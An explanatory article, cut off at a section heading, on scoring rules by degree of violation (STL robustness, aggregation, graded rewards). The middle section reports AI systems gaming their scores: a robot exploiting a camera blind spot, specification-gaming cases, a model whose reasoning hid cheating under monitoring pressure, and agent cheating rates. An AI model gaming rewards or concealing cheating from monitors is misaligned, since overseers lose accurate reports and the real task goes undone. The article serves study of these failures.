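# Scoring AI rules by degree of violation, and how the scores are gamed

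## Why rules are scored by degree

Rules for AI systems usually state a requirement, such as keeping a certain distance, staying under a certain speed, or leaving dangerous advice out of an answer. A person or program checking such a rule can give a pass-fail verdict, which records only whether the system kept the rule, or a graded score, which is any number that shows how far the system kept or broke it. Engineers in control and robotics compute graded scores from a machine's recorded movements. Designers of self-driving cars use them to compare the manoeuvres open to a car. Developers of language models get them by marking answers against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

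Suppose a hospital delivery robot has two rules: it must always stay at least 1 m from people, and it must never exceed 2 m/s. One day it passes a visitor at 99 cm, and the next day it runs into one. A pass-fail check marks the distance rule as broken on both days, although the first breach is only 1 cm and the second may injure someone. Two simple graded scores distinguish these cases. The violation score used below is the shortfall in metres, so it is zero whenever the robot keeps the rule and grows with the breach. The signed score is the closest approach minus 1 m.

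| Run | Closest approach | Verdict | Violation score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 1.50 m | kept | 0 | +0.50 |
| Narrow pass | 1.01 m | kept | 0 | +0.01 |
| Slight breach | 0.99 m | broken | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Collision | 0 m | broken | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Scoring a rule by degree means deciding what makes one breach worse than another, and there is often more than one sensible answer. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) discuss a car with a speed limit of 45 km/h. They call a penalty of 0 for keeping the limit and 1 for breaking it "not very useful in practice", because a car may sometimes have to break the limit for a more important reason and should then break it as little as possible. They suggest scoring the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess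 speed.

The two suggested scores, time over the limit and that time multiplied by the excess speed, can rank the same violations differently. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 2 m/s, and it travels at 2.1 m/s for ten seconds in one run and at 3 m/s for two seconds in another. The first run is five times worse if only time counts (10 against 2), but the second is twice as bad if time is multiplied by excess speed (2 × 1 = 2 against 10 × 0.1 = 1). For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues propose scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot moving at 1 m/s carries a quarter of the energy it carries at 2 m/s. Under this score, a robot that cannot avoid hitting someone therefore has a strong reason to brake first.

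### Margins and conflicts

Engineers want to know how close a successful run came to failure. A robot that clears a visitor by 1.01 m has kept the rule, but if its distance sensor is off by 5 cm, it may have broken it. Unlike the verdict, the signed score shows this narrow margin. Researchers working on signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, usually call such a score robustness. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes it as a signed distance from violation, so a positive value means the rule holds with some room to spare. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) likewise describes the size of the number as the strength of satisfaction or violation.

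Rules also conflict. Suppose someone steps out of a doorway, and the robot can either brake and end up 0.8 m away or speed up to 2.2 m/s and get clear. Each choice breaks one rule, so counting broken rules doesn't show which is better. Censi and colleagues say that self-driving cars often meet situations in which no manoeuvre satisfies every rule, so their method forbids no outcome outright and the car picks the least bad one available. That requires comparing the sizes of the breaches. Graded scores measure each breach, here 0.2 m too close or 0.2 m/s too fast, but someone still has to decide how to weigh metres against metres per second.

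### Learning from a number

The remaining reason for grading is how these systems learn. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, then an algorithm called the optimizer changes the system to make it more likely to repeat whatever brought a high reward. The optimizer typically does this by adjusting the many internal numbers of a neural network a little at a time. The system's policy is what it has learned so far to do in each situation. For the delivery robot, the policy connects sensor readings (a person 3 m ahead, own speed 1.5 m/s) to motor commands.

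*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) sets out the standard formal version. It defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state of the world. It measures the policy's performance by the total reward it can expect to collect over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the largest expected total. Because the rule itself is not part of that sum, the designers have to use the rewards to express whatever they want the robot to do about visitors.

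A beginner that always fails learns nothing useful from a pass-fail reward, because near misses and disasters all earn zero and the optimizer can't favour the near misses. A graded reward scores near misses higher, so a learner can improve long before its first success. Adalat and Belardinelli make this argument about formal rules, writing that checking them as true or false "inherently leads to sparse rewards", which often arrive only when the system has satisfied the whole rule.

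In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the system makes several attempts at the same task. The optimizer subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the robot makes six runs past a visitor and comes within 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 m. Under a pass-fail reward, all six runs earn 0, so the average and every difference from it are also 0, and the reward provides no training signal. If the reward is instead minus the violation score, the runs earn −0.6, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The average is −0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.15. The 0.9 m run then scores roughly +1.3 and the 0.4 m run roughly −2.0, so the optimizer moves the policy towards the first and away from the second, even though both runs broke the rule.

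Developers of language models run into the same problem. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about heart disease. They point out that the model receives little or no learning signal from a question if all its sampled answers earn the same reward, so their reward gives partial credit, for instance to an answer that meets 17 of 18 criteria. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes runs on mathematics problems in which the model always got the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. In the hardest run, 70% of the training steps produced no learning signal. The guide compares a pass-fail reward to a cliff, flat at the top and bottom, and a graded reward to a ramp.

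A model has less need for a graded score when it already succeeds often, and a pass-fail reward can evidently be enough. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a pass-fail reward on models that solve puzzles by generating video. On mazes, success rose from 66% to 73% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a much harder puzzle, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

The grading can also be coarse. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared rewards for training agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Training with a pass-fail reward made the agent worse in four of five runs, while training with a graded reward improved it in four of five. Rounding the graded reward to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) preserved 96% of its advantage over pass-fail. Five runs is a small number, but the result fits the arithmetic above, in which what matters most is that failed attempts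 don't all get the same score.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model to do long jobs at a computer's command line, each scored by a set of automatic checks. At first many jobs were too hard for the model to finish, and under a pass-fail reward an attempt that passed half the checks got the same zero as one that passed none. They switched to a reward of 1/20 of a point for each check passed. They preferred this to rewarding the fraction passed because their harder jobs had more checks. Passing half the checks scores 0.5 on a hard job with twenty checks but 0.1 on an easy job with four. The model trained this way rose from 49.4% to 64.0% on a standard test, while an earlier attempt with pass-fail reward rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%. The two attempts also differed in their training tasks and starting models, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the reward.

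### The number and the rule

A score needs to be much more accurate when it drives training than when people only read it, even if the same program computes it. Suppose the hospital grades 1,000 runs of its robot from 0 to 1. It grades 998 of them correctly, with an average of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.9. In the other two, the robot brushed past someone in the blind spot of its front camera, but the software recorded an empty corridor and gave the runs a perfect 1.0. These two mistakes hardly matter in a monthly report, because they raise the average only from 0.6 to 0.6008. In training, however, they are the two highest-scoring runs of the month, so the optimizer pushes the policy towards whatever the robot did in them. The next thousand runs then contain more of the same behavior, which grows from 0.2% of the data into a habit.

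Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a measure that changed once training acted on it. When a small training run put pressure on the model's written reasoning, talk of cheating in that reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without that pressure, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant.

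The problem with every graded score is that it only stands in for the rule. The hospital wants people to be safe from its robot, so it wrote a rule about distance and computes a score from camera footage. Training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including driving where the camera cannot see. Researchers call this gaming the score, which means raising it in a way that does not serve what it was meant to measure.

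*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) collects around 60 examples of AI systems that satisfied the literal objective without achieving its purpose. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. A better learning algorithm can make this problem worse, the paper adds, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

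A pass-fail check on the same faulty camera would be just as easy to fool, so grading does not cause the whole problem. But partial credit can create additional loopholes. In another of the examples, the designers of a boat-racing game wanted the boat to finish quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Yang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with their reward for each check passed. In experiments with a smaller model, the reward encouraged the model to prolong its attempts to pass more checks, and the number of steps grew out of control. They watched for this in the main run and did not see it. It remains disputed whether partial credit helps a learner enough to justify the added risk of loopholes.

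Economists knew about the general problem before machine learning researchers did. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control, and how Marilyn Strathern later gave the point its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

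A measure does not always fail in this way. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the gap between the score and the true goal as an error, and compares how prone the goal and the error are to extreme values. If very good outcomes are more common than very large errors, choosing the highest scores still mostly selects good outcomes, and further optimization helps. As large errors become relatively more common, they account for more of the highest scores. Pushing harder on the score then stops helping, and in the worst case it makes the true outcome worse. For the hospital, the result depends on how often its robot can find a blind spot compared with how often it can find a better route.

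Current AI agents differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the share as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan lists another Google DeepMind model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. The tests cover finished models regardless of the rewards their developers used, so they provide little evidence about graded rewards in particular.

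## Robustness: the distance from breaking a rule

The hospital robot's signed score, its closest approach minus 1 m, covers one rule about one quantity. Engineers also want to score rules that involve deadlines, conditions and several quantities. They can write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which has a fixed procedure for computing their robustness.

### Writing rules in STL

STL rules are about signals, such as the robot's speed or its clearance (the distance to the nearest person). *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version of the language. Its smallest unit is the predicate, a statement that is true or false at each moment. Each predicate has a function that is zero or positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false. For "at least 1 m from people", the natural function is clearance − 1,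 and for "no faster than 2 m/s", it is 2 − speed.

Engineers combine predicates using "not", "and", "or" and words about time. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every moment in a time window, while "eventually" requires it to hold at at least one moment. "A until B" requires B to become true within the window and A to hold up to that point. Logicians read "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

A time window starts when its part of the rule applies, so engineers can nest windows. In the rule "always, if someone is within 2 m, then eventually, within 3 seconds, the speed is below 1 m/s", the three seconds start afresh at every moment when someone is within 2 m. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, 2015) lists other useful combinations, including "eventually always" for a system that settles down for good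 and "always eventually" for something that keeps recurring.

### Distance to the opposite verdict

The idea of scoring such rules by distance comes from *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009). The paper uses metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and Hoxha and colleagues apply results from one logic directly to the other. Fainekos and Pappas open with the rule "if the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". They plot two signals that satisfy the rule, but the second barely does, and a little random noise is enough to make it fail.

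Fainekos and Pappas treat each complete behaviour as a point in the space of all possible behaviours. The distance between two behaviours is the largest gap between them at any moment. A rule splits this space into two groups, behaviours that follow it and behaviours that break it. The robustness degree is the distance from the recorded behaviour to the nearest behaviour in the other group. It is positive if the recorded behaviour follows the rule and negative if it breaks it.

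Suppose the robot records its clearance once a second and gets 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4 m. Only the 0.8 m reading breaks the distance rule. The nearest behaviour that keeps the rule has 1.0 m there and is otherwise identical, so the robustness degree is −0.2. If that reading had been 1.3 m, the robot would have kept the rule. The smallest change that would break it would then be lowering the 1.2 m reading by just over 0.2 m, so the degree would be +0.2. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) explains robustness the same way, with the example of a small racing car whose run has a robustness of 1 if it comes within 1 m of a wall.

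The distance also works as a guarantee. With a degree of +0.2, every behaviour that stays within 20 cm of the recorded one at every moment also keeps the rule, so a sensor error of 5 cm can't have hidden a breach. Fainekos and Pappas use the same reasoning for what happens between readings. Suppose the clearance can change by at most 2 m each second. With ten readings a second, it can dip no more than 10 cm below the lower of two neighbouring readings, so a score of +0.2 rules out a breach between them. With one reading a second, it could dip by a metre, so a breach could go unrecorded despite the same score.

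### Computing the score from its parts

Computing the distance directly requires knowing every behaviour that obeys the rule, but Fainekos and Pappas point out that this set generally has no formula. They therefore compute a substitute from the recorded signal alone, starting with the predicates and working outwards through the rule.

| Part of the rule | Its score |
|---|---|
| Predicate | the margin, e.g. clearance − 1 |
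| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A in the window |
| eventually A | the largest score of A in the window |

"And" takes the smaller score because a pair of rules is only as safe as the one closer to failure. "Always" applies "and" across every moment of a run, and "eventually" applies "or". The robot's speeds in the same run were 1.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.4 m/s.

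| Second | Clearance | Clearance − 1 | Speed | 2 − speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 m | +0.5 | 1.5 m/s | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 m | +0.2 | 1.6 m/s | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 m | −0.2 | 1.9 m/s | +0.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 m | +0.4 | 1.4 m/s | +0.6 |

"Always at least 1 m away" scores −0.2, the smallest number in its column, and "always at most 2 m/s" scores +0.1. The two rules joined by "and" score −0.2, which is negative because the robot broke the distance rule and therefore broke the pair.

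Scoring an "until" rule takes one more step. Suppose the robot must stay at or below 2 m/s until it is within 0.5 m of the ward door, and its distances from the door each second are 5.2, 3.6, 1.9 and 0.2 m. The door margin is 0.5 m minus the distance. Each second's value is the smallest of that second's door margin and the speed margins of all earlier seconds, which gives −4.7, −3.1, −1.4 and +0.1. The score is the largest of these values, +0.1. The robot ended 0.3 m inside the 0.5 m threshold, but on the way it came within 0.1 m/s of the speed limit.

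The same arithmetic extends to richer languages. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) score a signal against a rule that it must settle after a switch. Within 10 time units, the signal must come within 0.5 of some constant level and stay there for 8 units. Their method takes the largest score over all possible levels and starting times. In their example, the best stretch of the signal runs from 1.75 to 3.0, a spread of 1.25, but the rule permits only 1.0. The score is −0.125 because the stretch's maximum would have to be lowered, and its minimum raised, by 0.125 each to meet the rule.

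### Why the result is an estimate

The recursive score can be smaller than the true distance. Fainekos and Pappas show this with a rule that a signal must always lie in at least one of two overlapping ranges, −1 to 2 or −2 to 1. If these ranges are permitted zones along a corridor, measured in metres, a robot standing at 0 would have to move 2 m in either direction to leave both, so the true distance is 2. But the robot is only 1 m from the nearer edge of each zone, and the recursive score is the larger of those two distances, which is 1. The score is too small because it is calculated from each zone separately, although together the zones cover everything from −2 to 2.

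A more extreme example is the rule that a signal must, at every moment, be either at or above 0 or at or below 0. No signal can break this rule, so the true distance from breaking it is infinite, yet a signal that stays at 0 gets a score of 0.

The recursive score can also understate a breach. Suppose a robot must stay inside a yard and ends up 3 m too far east and 4 m too far north. It is 5 m from the corner of the yard, but its score is −4 because only the larger of the two breaches counts.

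Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursive score is never further from zero than the true distance, so it is a cautious safety margin. The two are equal when the system keeps a rule that uses only "and" and "always", or breaks a rule that uses only "or" and "eventually".

### What the sign and the size mean

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a positive robustness score means the system kept the rule and a negative score means it broke the rule. This property is called soundness. A score of exactly zero can mean either. For example, a robot with a clearance of exactly 1 m scores 0 under both "at least 1 m" and "more than 1 m", but it has kept the first rule and broken the second.

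Soundness does not constrain the size of the score. Fainekos and Pappas define a predicate's score as a distance, but the form of STL that Das and colleagues give allows any function with the right sign. An engineer could write the robot's distance rule with clearance² − 1 instead of clearance − 1, since both are negative below 1 m and positive above it. At a clearance of 3 m, the squared version gives +8, but a shift of just over 2 m would break the rule, so the score is no longer a distance.

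For a single "always" rule, the choice between clearance − 1 and clearance² − 1 does little harm, because both versions put runs in the same order. Although both are sound, the choice matters when rules are combined. Suppose the robot passes someone at 0.8 m and also exceeds its speed limit by 0.3 m/s. With clearance − 1, the margins are −0.2 for distance and −0.3 for speed, and the combined score is the lower one, −0.3. With clearance² − 1, the distance margin is −0.36, so the combined score comes from distance instead of speed.

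Das and colleagues prove a related limit on how quickly the robustness score can change. If no predicate function changes by more than a certain multiple of the change in the signals, neither does the score for the whole rule. But this limit depends on the predicates, so an engineer who multiplies every function by 100 also makes the score 100 times as sensitive.

Robustness also doesn't measure how hard one would have to push the system to make it fail. A score of +0.2 means that the robot's path could shift by 20 cm without a breach. A slight slope in the floor might be enough to cause that shift, or it might take a violent shove, and the score would be the same in either case. Das and colleagues define resilience as the largest disturbance under which the system still keeps its rule from a given starting point. They compute lower bounds on it, using a model of how the system moves. Because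 of chance, repeated runs of one system also get different scores, which Cleaveland and colleagues summarise with measures of risk.

### Units and the scale problem

The minimum compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit. Suppose that in the original run, with its clearance of 0.8 m, the robot had also broken the speed limit by 0.5 m/s. The margins would be −0.2 for clearance and −0.5 for speed, so the combined score would be −0.5 and speed would count as the worse breach. If clearance were recorded in centimetres, its margin would be −20 while the speed margin stayed at −0.5, and clearance would count as the worse breach even though the robot had behaved identically.

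Chalupa and colleagues write that a score which mixes physical units in this way "lacks a direct physical interpretation", and that their method inherits the problem from STL. They suggest dividing each quantity by a known operating range, which makes every margin a plain number, but the engineers must still choose which range to use. Suppose they divide each of the robot's breaches by the worst breach possible. The worst clearance breach is 1 m, so the clearance score is −0.2. If the robot's top speed is 3 m/s, it can exceed the limit by at most 1 m/s, and the speed score is −0.5. If the robot had a motor that could reach 5 m/s, the speed score for the same run would be −0.17, and clearance would become the worse breach.

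The problem has practical consequences in falsification, the search for inputs that make a system break a rule. Hoxha and colleagues describe a program that picks inputs for a simulated system, computes the robustness of the resulting run, and uses that score to choose new inputs that should lower it. The search succeeds when the score turns negative. In one of their examples, the input is the throttle of a simulated car over 30 seconds, and the rule is that the car always stays under 120 km/h or the engine always stays below 4,500 rpm. The search found a throttle pattern that broke both limits. When a search finds nothing, the rule may still be breakable, because no general procedure can determine whether such a system can break a rule.

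*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes a "scale problem" in these searches. One of its rules requires a car to be moving faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4,000 rpm. At each moment the score is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and 60 km/h, that is the larger of 1,000 and 40. If the car then slows to 21 km/h at the same rpm, the score is still 1,000, although the speed condition has almost failed. The score doesn't reflect changes in speed until the engine is close to 4,000 rpm. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the problem worse, because it would multiply the engine term by 60.

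To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that limits both vehicle speed and engine speed. They rescaled only the vehicle speed, multiplying the signal and its limit by the same factor, which left the rule's meaning unchanged. They then ran Breach, an established falsification tool, 30 times on each of five versions of the rule. The table gives the average number of runs that found a breach, alongside results for their own method.

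| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 of 30 | 29.4 of 30 |
| 1 | 11.2 of 30 | 28.0 of 30 |
| 10 | 0.4 of 30 | 27.6 of 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 of 30 | 28.0 of 30 |

Rescaling the signals so that their margins are similar in size can make the search worse. Multiplying vehicle speed by 10 roughly evens out the margins, but Breach, which already did poorly at finding violations, then found almost none. Zhang and colleagues observed that one of these searches was directed at pushing the engine past its limit of 4,780 rpm, which this simulated car could not do. Multiplying speed by 0.01 instead makes its margin tiny, so the minimum nearly always comes from speed, the limit that the car could break. The best scale therefore depended on which limit was breakable, and nobody knows that before the search.

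Their own method keeps the two scores separate. It works on one part of the rule at a time and favors the part where it has made more progress, measured as a share of that part's starting score. A fall from 50 to 40 counts as 20% progress, whatever the unit. Like the bandit algorithms in the paper's title, it also tries the less promising part now and then. On a harder problem about fuel control, the method found breaches in only about half its runs, though changing the scale again made little difference.

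This solution suits falsification because a search needs to find only one breach, without judging which of two breaches is worse. A robot choosing between two bad manoeuvres has to make that judgement, as does a designer who uses robustness as a reward. Replacing the minimum and maximum with other fixed operations doesn't always solve the scale problem either. Zhang and colleagues note that it remained when one group used addition and multiplication instead.

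*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) keeps a single score and rescales it to between 0 and 1, using the range of values that matters for each rule and signal. A run with a lower rescaled score is proportionally closer to a breach, though another run may be closer in absolute terms.

### Time robustness

All the scores so far measure how far a signal's value can move, but systems can also fail by being early or late. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) gives the example of two cars that must reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds. One gets there well before the deadline and the other only just in time. If both then settle at 90 km/h, both score +10 and look equally safe, because ordinary robustness takes the largest margin in the window.

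In 2010, Donzé and Maler proposed a score for timing. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) defines the score of a predicate at a given moment as the length of time its truth value stays the same, looking either forwards or backwards. The score is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The scores for "and", "always" and the other operators follow from the same minimum and maximum rules as before.

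If the faster car passes 80 km/h after 4 seconds, then at the 10-second deadline it has been above that speed for 6 seconds, so its backward-looking time robustness is 6. If the slower car passes 80 km/h after 9.5 seconds, it scores 0.5. Each car could have been delayed by that many seconds and still met the deadline.

Time robustness avoids the clash of units because every predicate contributes a length of time. Recording the robot's clearance in centimetres doesn't change the score, because the robot is still too close at the same moments. For the same reason, the score doesn't reflect how serious a breach is. A robot that spends two seconds 1 cm too close to a visitor gets the same score as one that spends two seconds pressed against the visitor.

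Rodionova and colleagues prove that time robustness is sound, except, as usual, when the score is zero. Zero scores often occur when readings are far apart. In the robot's run, the distance rule fails at second 2 and holds again at second 3. The failure lasts for no further readings, so the forward-looking score at second 2 is 0. The smallest score over the whole run is also 0, so we can't tell from it that the robot broke the rule.

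*Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) calls Donzé and Maler's definition of time robustness an initial attempt that left its properties unexamined. Controllers that maximise this score are also fairly recent. Because time robustness changes in jumps, methods that improve a system by small steps along a slope don't work on it. Rodionova and colleagues write the problem as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, then use a standard solver. They tested this on simulated drones and on a team of surveillance robots.

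### Ranking breaches without measuring them

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, grade rules without measurements. They start from linear temporal logic, an older language in which time is an endless series of steps and each basic statement is true or false at each step. They observe that "always p" can hold in only one way but fail in several, some plainly worse than others. Their logic therefore has five truth values.

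| Value of "always p" | What happens to p |
|---|---|
| 1111 | holds at every step |
| 0111 | fails at a finite number of steps, then holds for good |
| 0011 | holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | holds at only a finite number of steps |
| 0000 | never holds |

Robust linear temporal logic was designed to address a weakness in rules of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the system will behave properly". Suppose the hospital requires that if the automatic doors always open, the robot always keeps its distance. In ordinary logic, if a door sticks even once, the "if" part is false and the whole rule counts as kept, whatever the robot does. In robust linear temporal logic, the rule earns full marks only if the robot's part is satisfied at least as well as the doors' part. If the doors fail a finite number of times, the robot may break the distance rule only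 a finite number of times for the rule to earn full marks.

Tabuada and Neider wanted this grading to come from the rule itself, without a designer having to supply costs or measurements. They object that Fainekos and Pappas, and later Donzé and Maler, did not discuss why they chose their scoring operations. In *A science of CPS robustness*, Tabuada reports results from a tool that checked eight such rules on a model of a telephone system. Under ordinary logic, seven of the rules were false. Under the five-valued logic, three of those seven had the value 0011, meaning that the system could endlessly alternate between breaking the rule and keeping it. The other four had the more serious value 0001. The five-valued check took more computing time, in one case 541 seconds instead of 220.

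Because this logic has no units, it has no scale problem, but it discards most of the information in a robustness score. A robot that brushes against one visitor and then behaves perfectly gets the same value, 0111, as a robot that injures a thousand people before it starts to behave. Cleaveland and colleagues describe the robustness that researchers have added to linear temporal logic as "quite coarse". The five values also describe behaviour that never ends, so the hospital could not work them out from a day's log. It would need a model of everything the robot might go on to do.

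## Combining several rules into one score

The standard robustness score for two rules joined by "and" is the smaller of their two scores. A designer could average or multiply the scores instead, and researchers have invented more elaborate formulas. Turning several scores into one number is called aggregation, and each method rewards somewhat different behaviour.

To compare them, suppose the hospital divides each of its robot's margins by the corresponding limit. A clearance of 0.8 m is 0.2 m short of the 1 m limit, so it scores −0.2. A speed of 1.6 m/s is 0.4 m/s below the 2 m/s limit, so it scores +0.2, and standing still scores +1. The table gives four combined scores for each of five moments in the robot's day.

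| Distance | Speed | Minimum | Average | Product | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.36 | +0.2 |
| +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0.60 | +0.55 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.1 |
| −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0.40 | −0.1 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 | −0.2 |

Scores need to be between 0 and 1 before they are multiplied, because two breaches of −0.2 would otherwise give +0.04, which looks like a success. The product column therefore uses (1 + margin) ÷ 2 in place of each margin, so −0.2 becomes 0.4 and +0.2 becomes 0.6.

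### The minimum and shadowing

In the last three rows the minimum is −0.2, whether the robot is speeding, driving just under the limit or standing still. Slowing down doesn't raise the combined score because the distance rule has the lowest score. This is an example of shadowing, where an improvement on one rule leaves the combined score unchanged because another rule's score is lower.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, point out that shadowing makes it harder for a learner to improve by trial and error. Suppose six runs all bring the robot within 0.5 m of a visitor, at speeds between 2.2 and 2.8 m/s. Their speed scores range from −0.1 to −0.4, but the minimum is −0.5 every time, so comparing the six rewards gives an optimizer no basis for favoring the slower runs.

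Shadowing also happens within a single rule, since "always" takes the minimum over time. A robot that comes within 0.8 m of ten visitors gets the same score as one that comes that close to only one. In *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024) call this dependence on a single moment "locality" and shadowing between rules "masking". They maximised a close approximation to the minimum of five scores in small steps. At each step only the lowest score rose noticeably, until a different score became the lowest. All five eventually became positive, but only after many steps.

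The scale problem makes shadowing worse. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose position, on a scale from 0 to 10, must be above 5, and whose battery, on a scale from 0 to 100, must be above 30. At position 6, the minimum is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100. The paper recommends dividing each quantity by its range, which reduces the shadowing but doesn't remove it. The position margin becomes 0.1, so the score is still the same for every battery level from 40 to 100.

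The minimum does have an important advantage. However slowly the robot drives, it can't make up for being too close to someone.

### Sums and compensation

Averaging removes this protection. In the fourth row of the table, the robot is standing still but is 20 cm too close to a visitor, and its average is +0.4. That is twice the average for the first row, where the robot keeps both rules. Making up for a breach of one rule by scoring higher on another is called compensation.

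Giving distance more weight helps, but the speed score can still offset a small enough breach, whatever the weight. If distance counts ten times as much as speed, a stationary robot at 0.8 m scores 10 × −0.2 + 1 = −1, which correctly signals a breach. At 0.95 m, it scores 10 × −0.05 + 1 = +0.5, which hides the breach. A priority ordering avoids this by comparing runs on distance first and on speed only to break ties. Some designers do want compensation, for instance if they would accept a clearance of 99 cm in return for a much slower robot. But with a weighted sum, they have to accept compensation between every pair of rules, at a fixed rate.

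Averaging over time causes the same problem. In the four-second run from the previous section, the robot's clearance margins were +0.5, +0.2, −0.2 and +0.4 m. Their average is +0.225 m, although the robot broke the rule. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) nevertheless replaces the minimum in "always" with an average, because a controller that keeps replanning can compute it much faster. Because a positive average doesn't guarantee that the system kept the rule, the paper also adds the rule to the planning problem as a separate constraint. In its example, a pump had to keep the water in a tank above a certain level during two periods. The average-based plan gave more spare water overall, while the plan based on the minimum could withstand a larger worst-case disturbance.

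Another remedy is to add up only the breaches. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) analyses several ways of turning logical rules into training signals, including DL2. In the paper's version of DL2, each requirement contributes minus its violation score, and "and" adds these values. Standing still now scores 0, so it can't offset a breach of the distance rule. The total is 0 only if the robot keeps every rule.

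Breaches can still offset each other. If the robot reduces its speed breach from 0.4 to 0.1 while its distance breach grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the total improves from −0.6 to −0.5, even though the robot is now closer to the visitor. The total also doesn't measure how narrowly the robot kept its rules.

### Products

Multiplying scores works best when each score is 1 for a kept rule and falls towards 0 as the breach grows. The product is then 1 only if the system keeps every rule, and completely breaking any one rule makes it 0. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) lists the product as sound and free of the shadowing that affects the minimum. The CARLA driving simulator multiplies penalties for traffic offences, and some developers of language models multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score.

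In the table's product column, kept rules also earn credit for their margins. As a result, a stationary robot that is too close scores 0.40, more than the 0.36 for narrowly keeping both rules. Capping the score of each kept rule at 1 solves this, but a product still lets a better score on one rule make up for a worse breach of another. Scores of 0.5 and 1 multiply to 0.5, slightly more than the 0.49 from two scores of 0.7.

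Products also give a weak signal to a system that scores poorly on every rule. With two rules, raising one score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product if the other score is 0.9, but only 0.01 if it is 0.1. With ten rules at 0.5 each, the product is about 0.001, and fixing one of them completely raises it to about 0.002. The system gets some credit for that fix, unlike with the minimum, but random variation between runs could easily hide such a small increase.

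### The arithmetic-geometric mean

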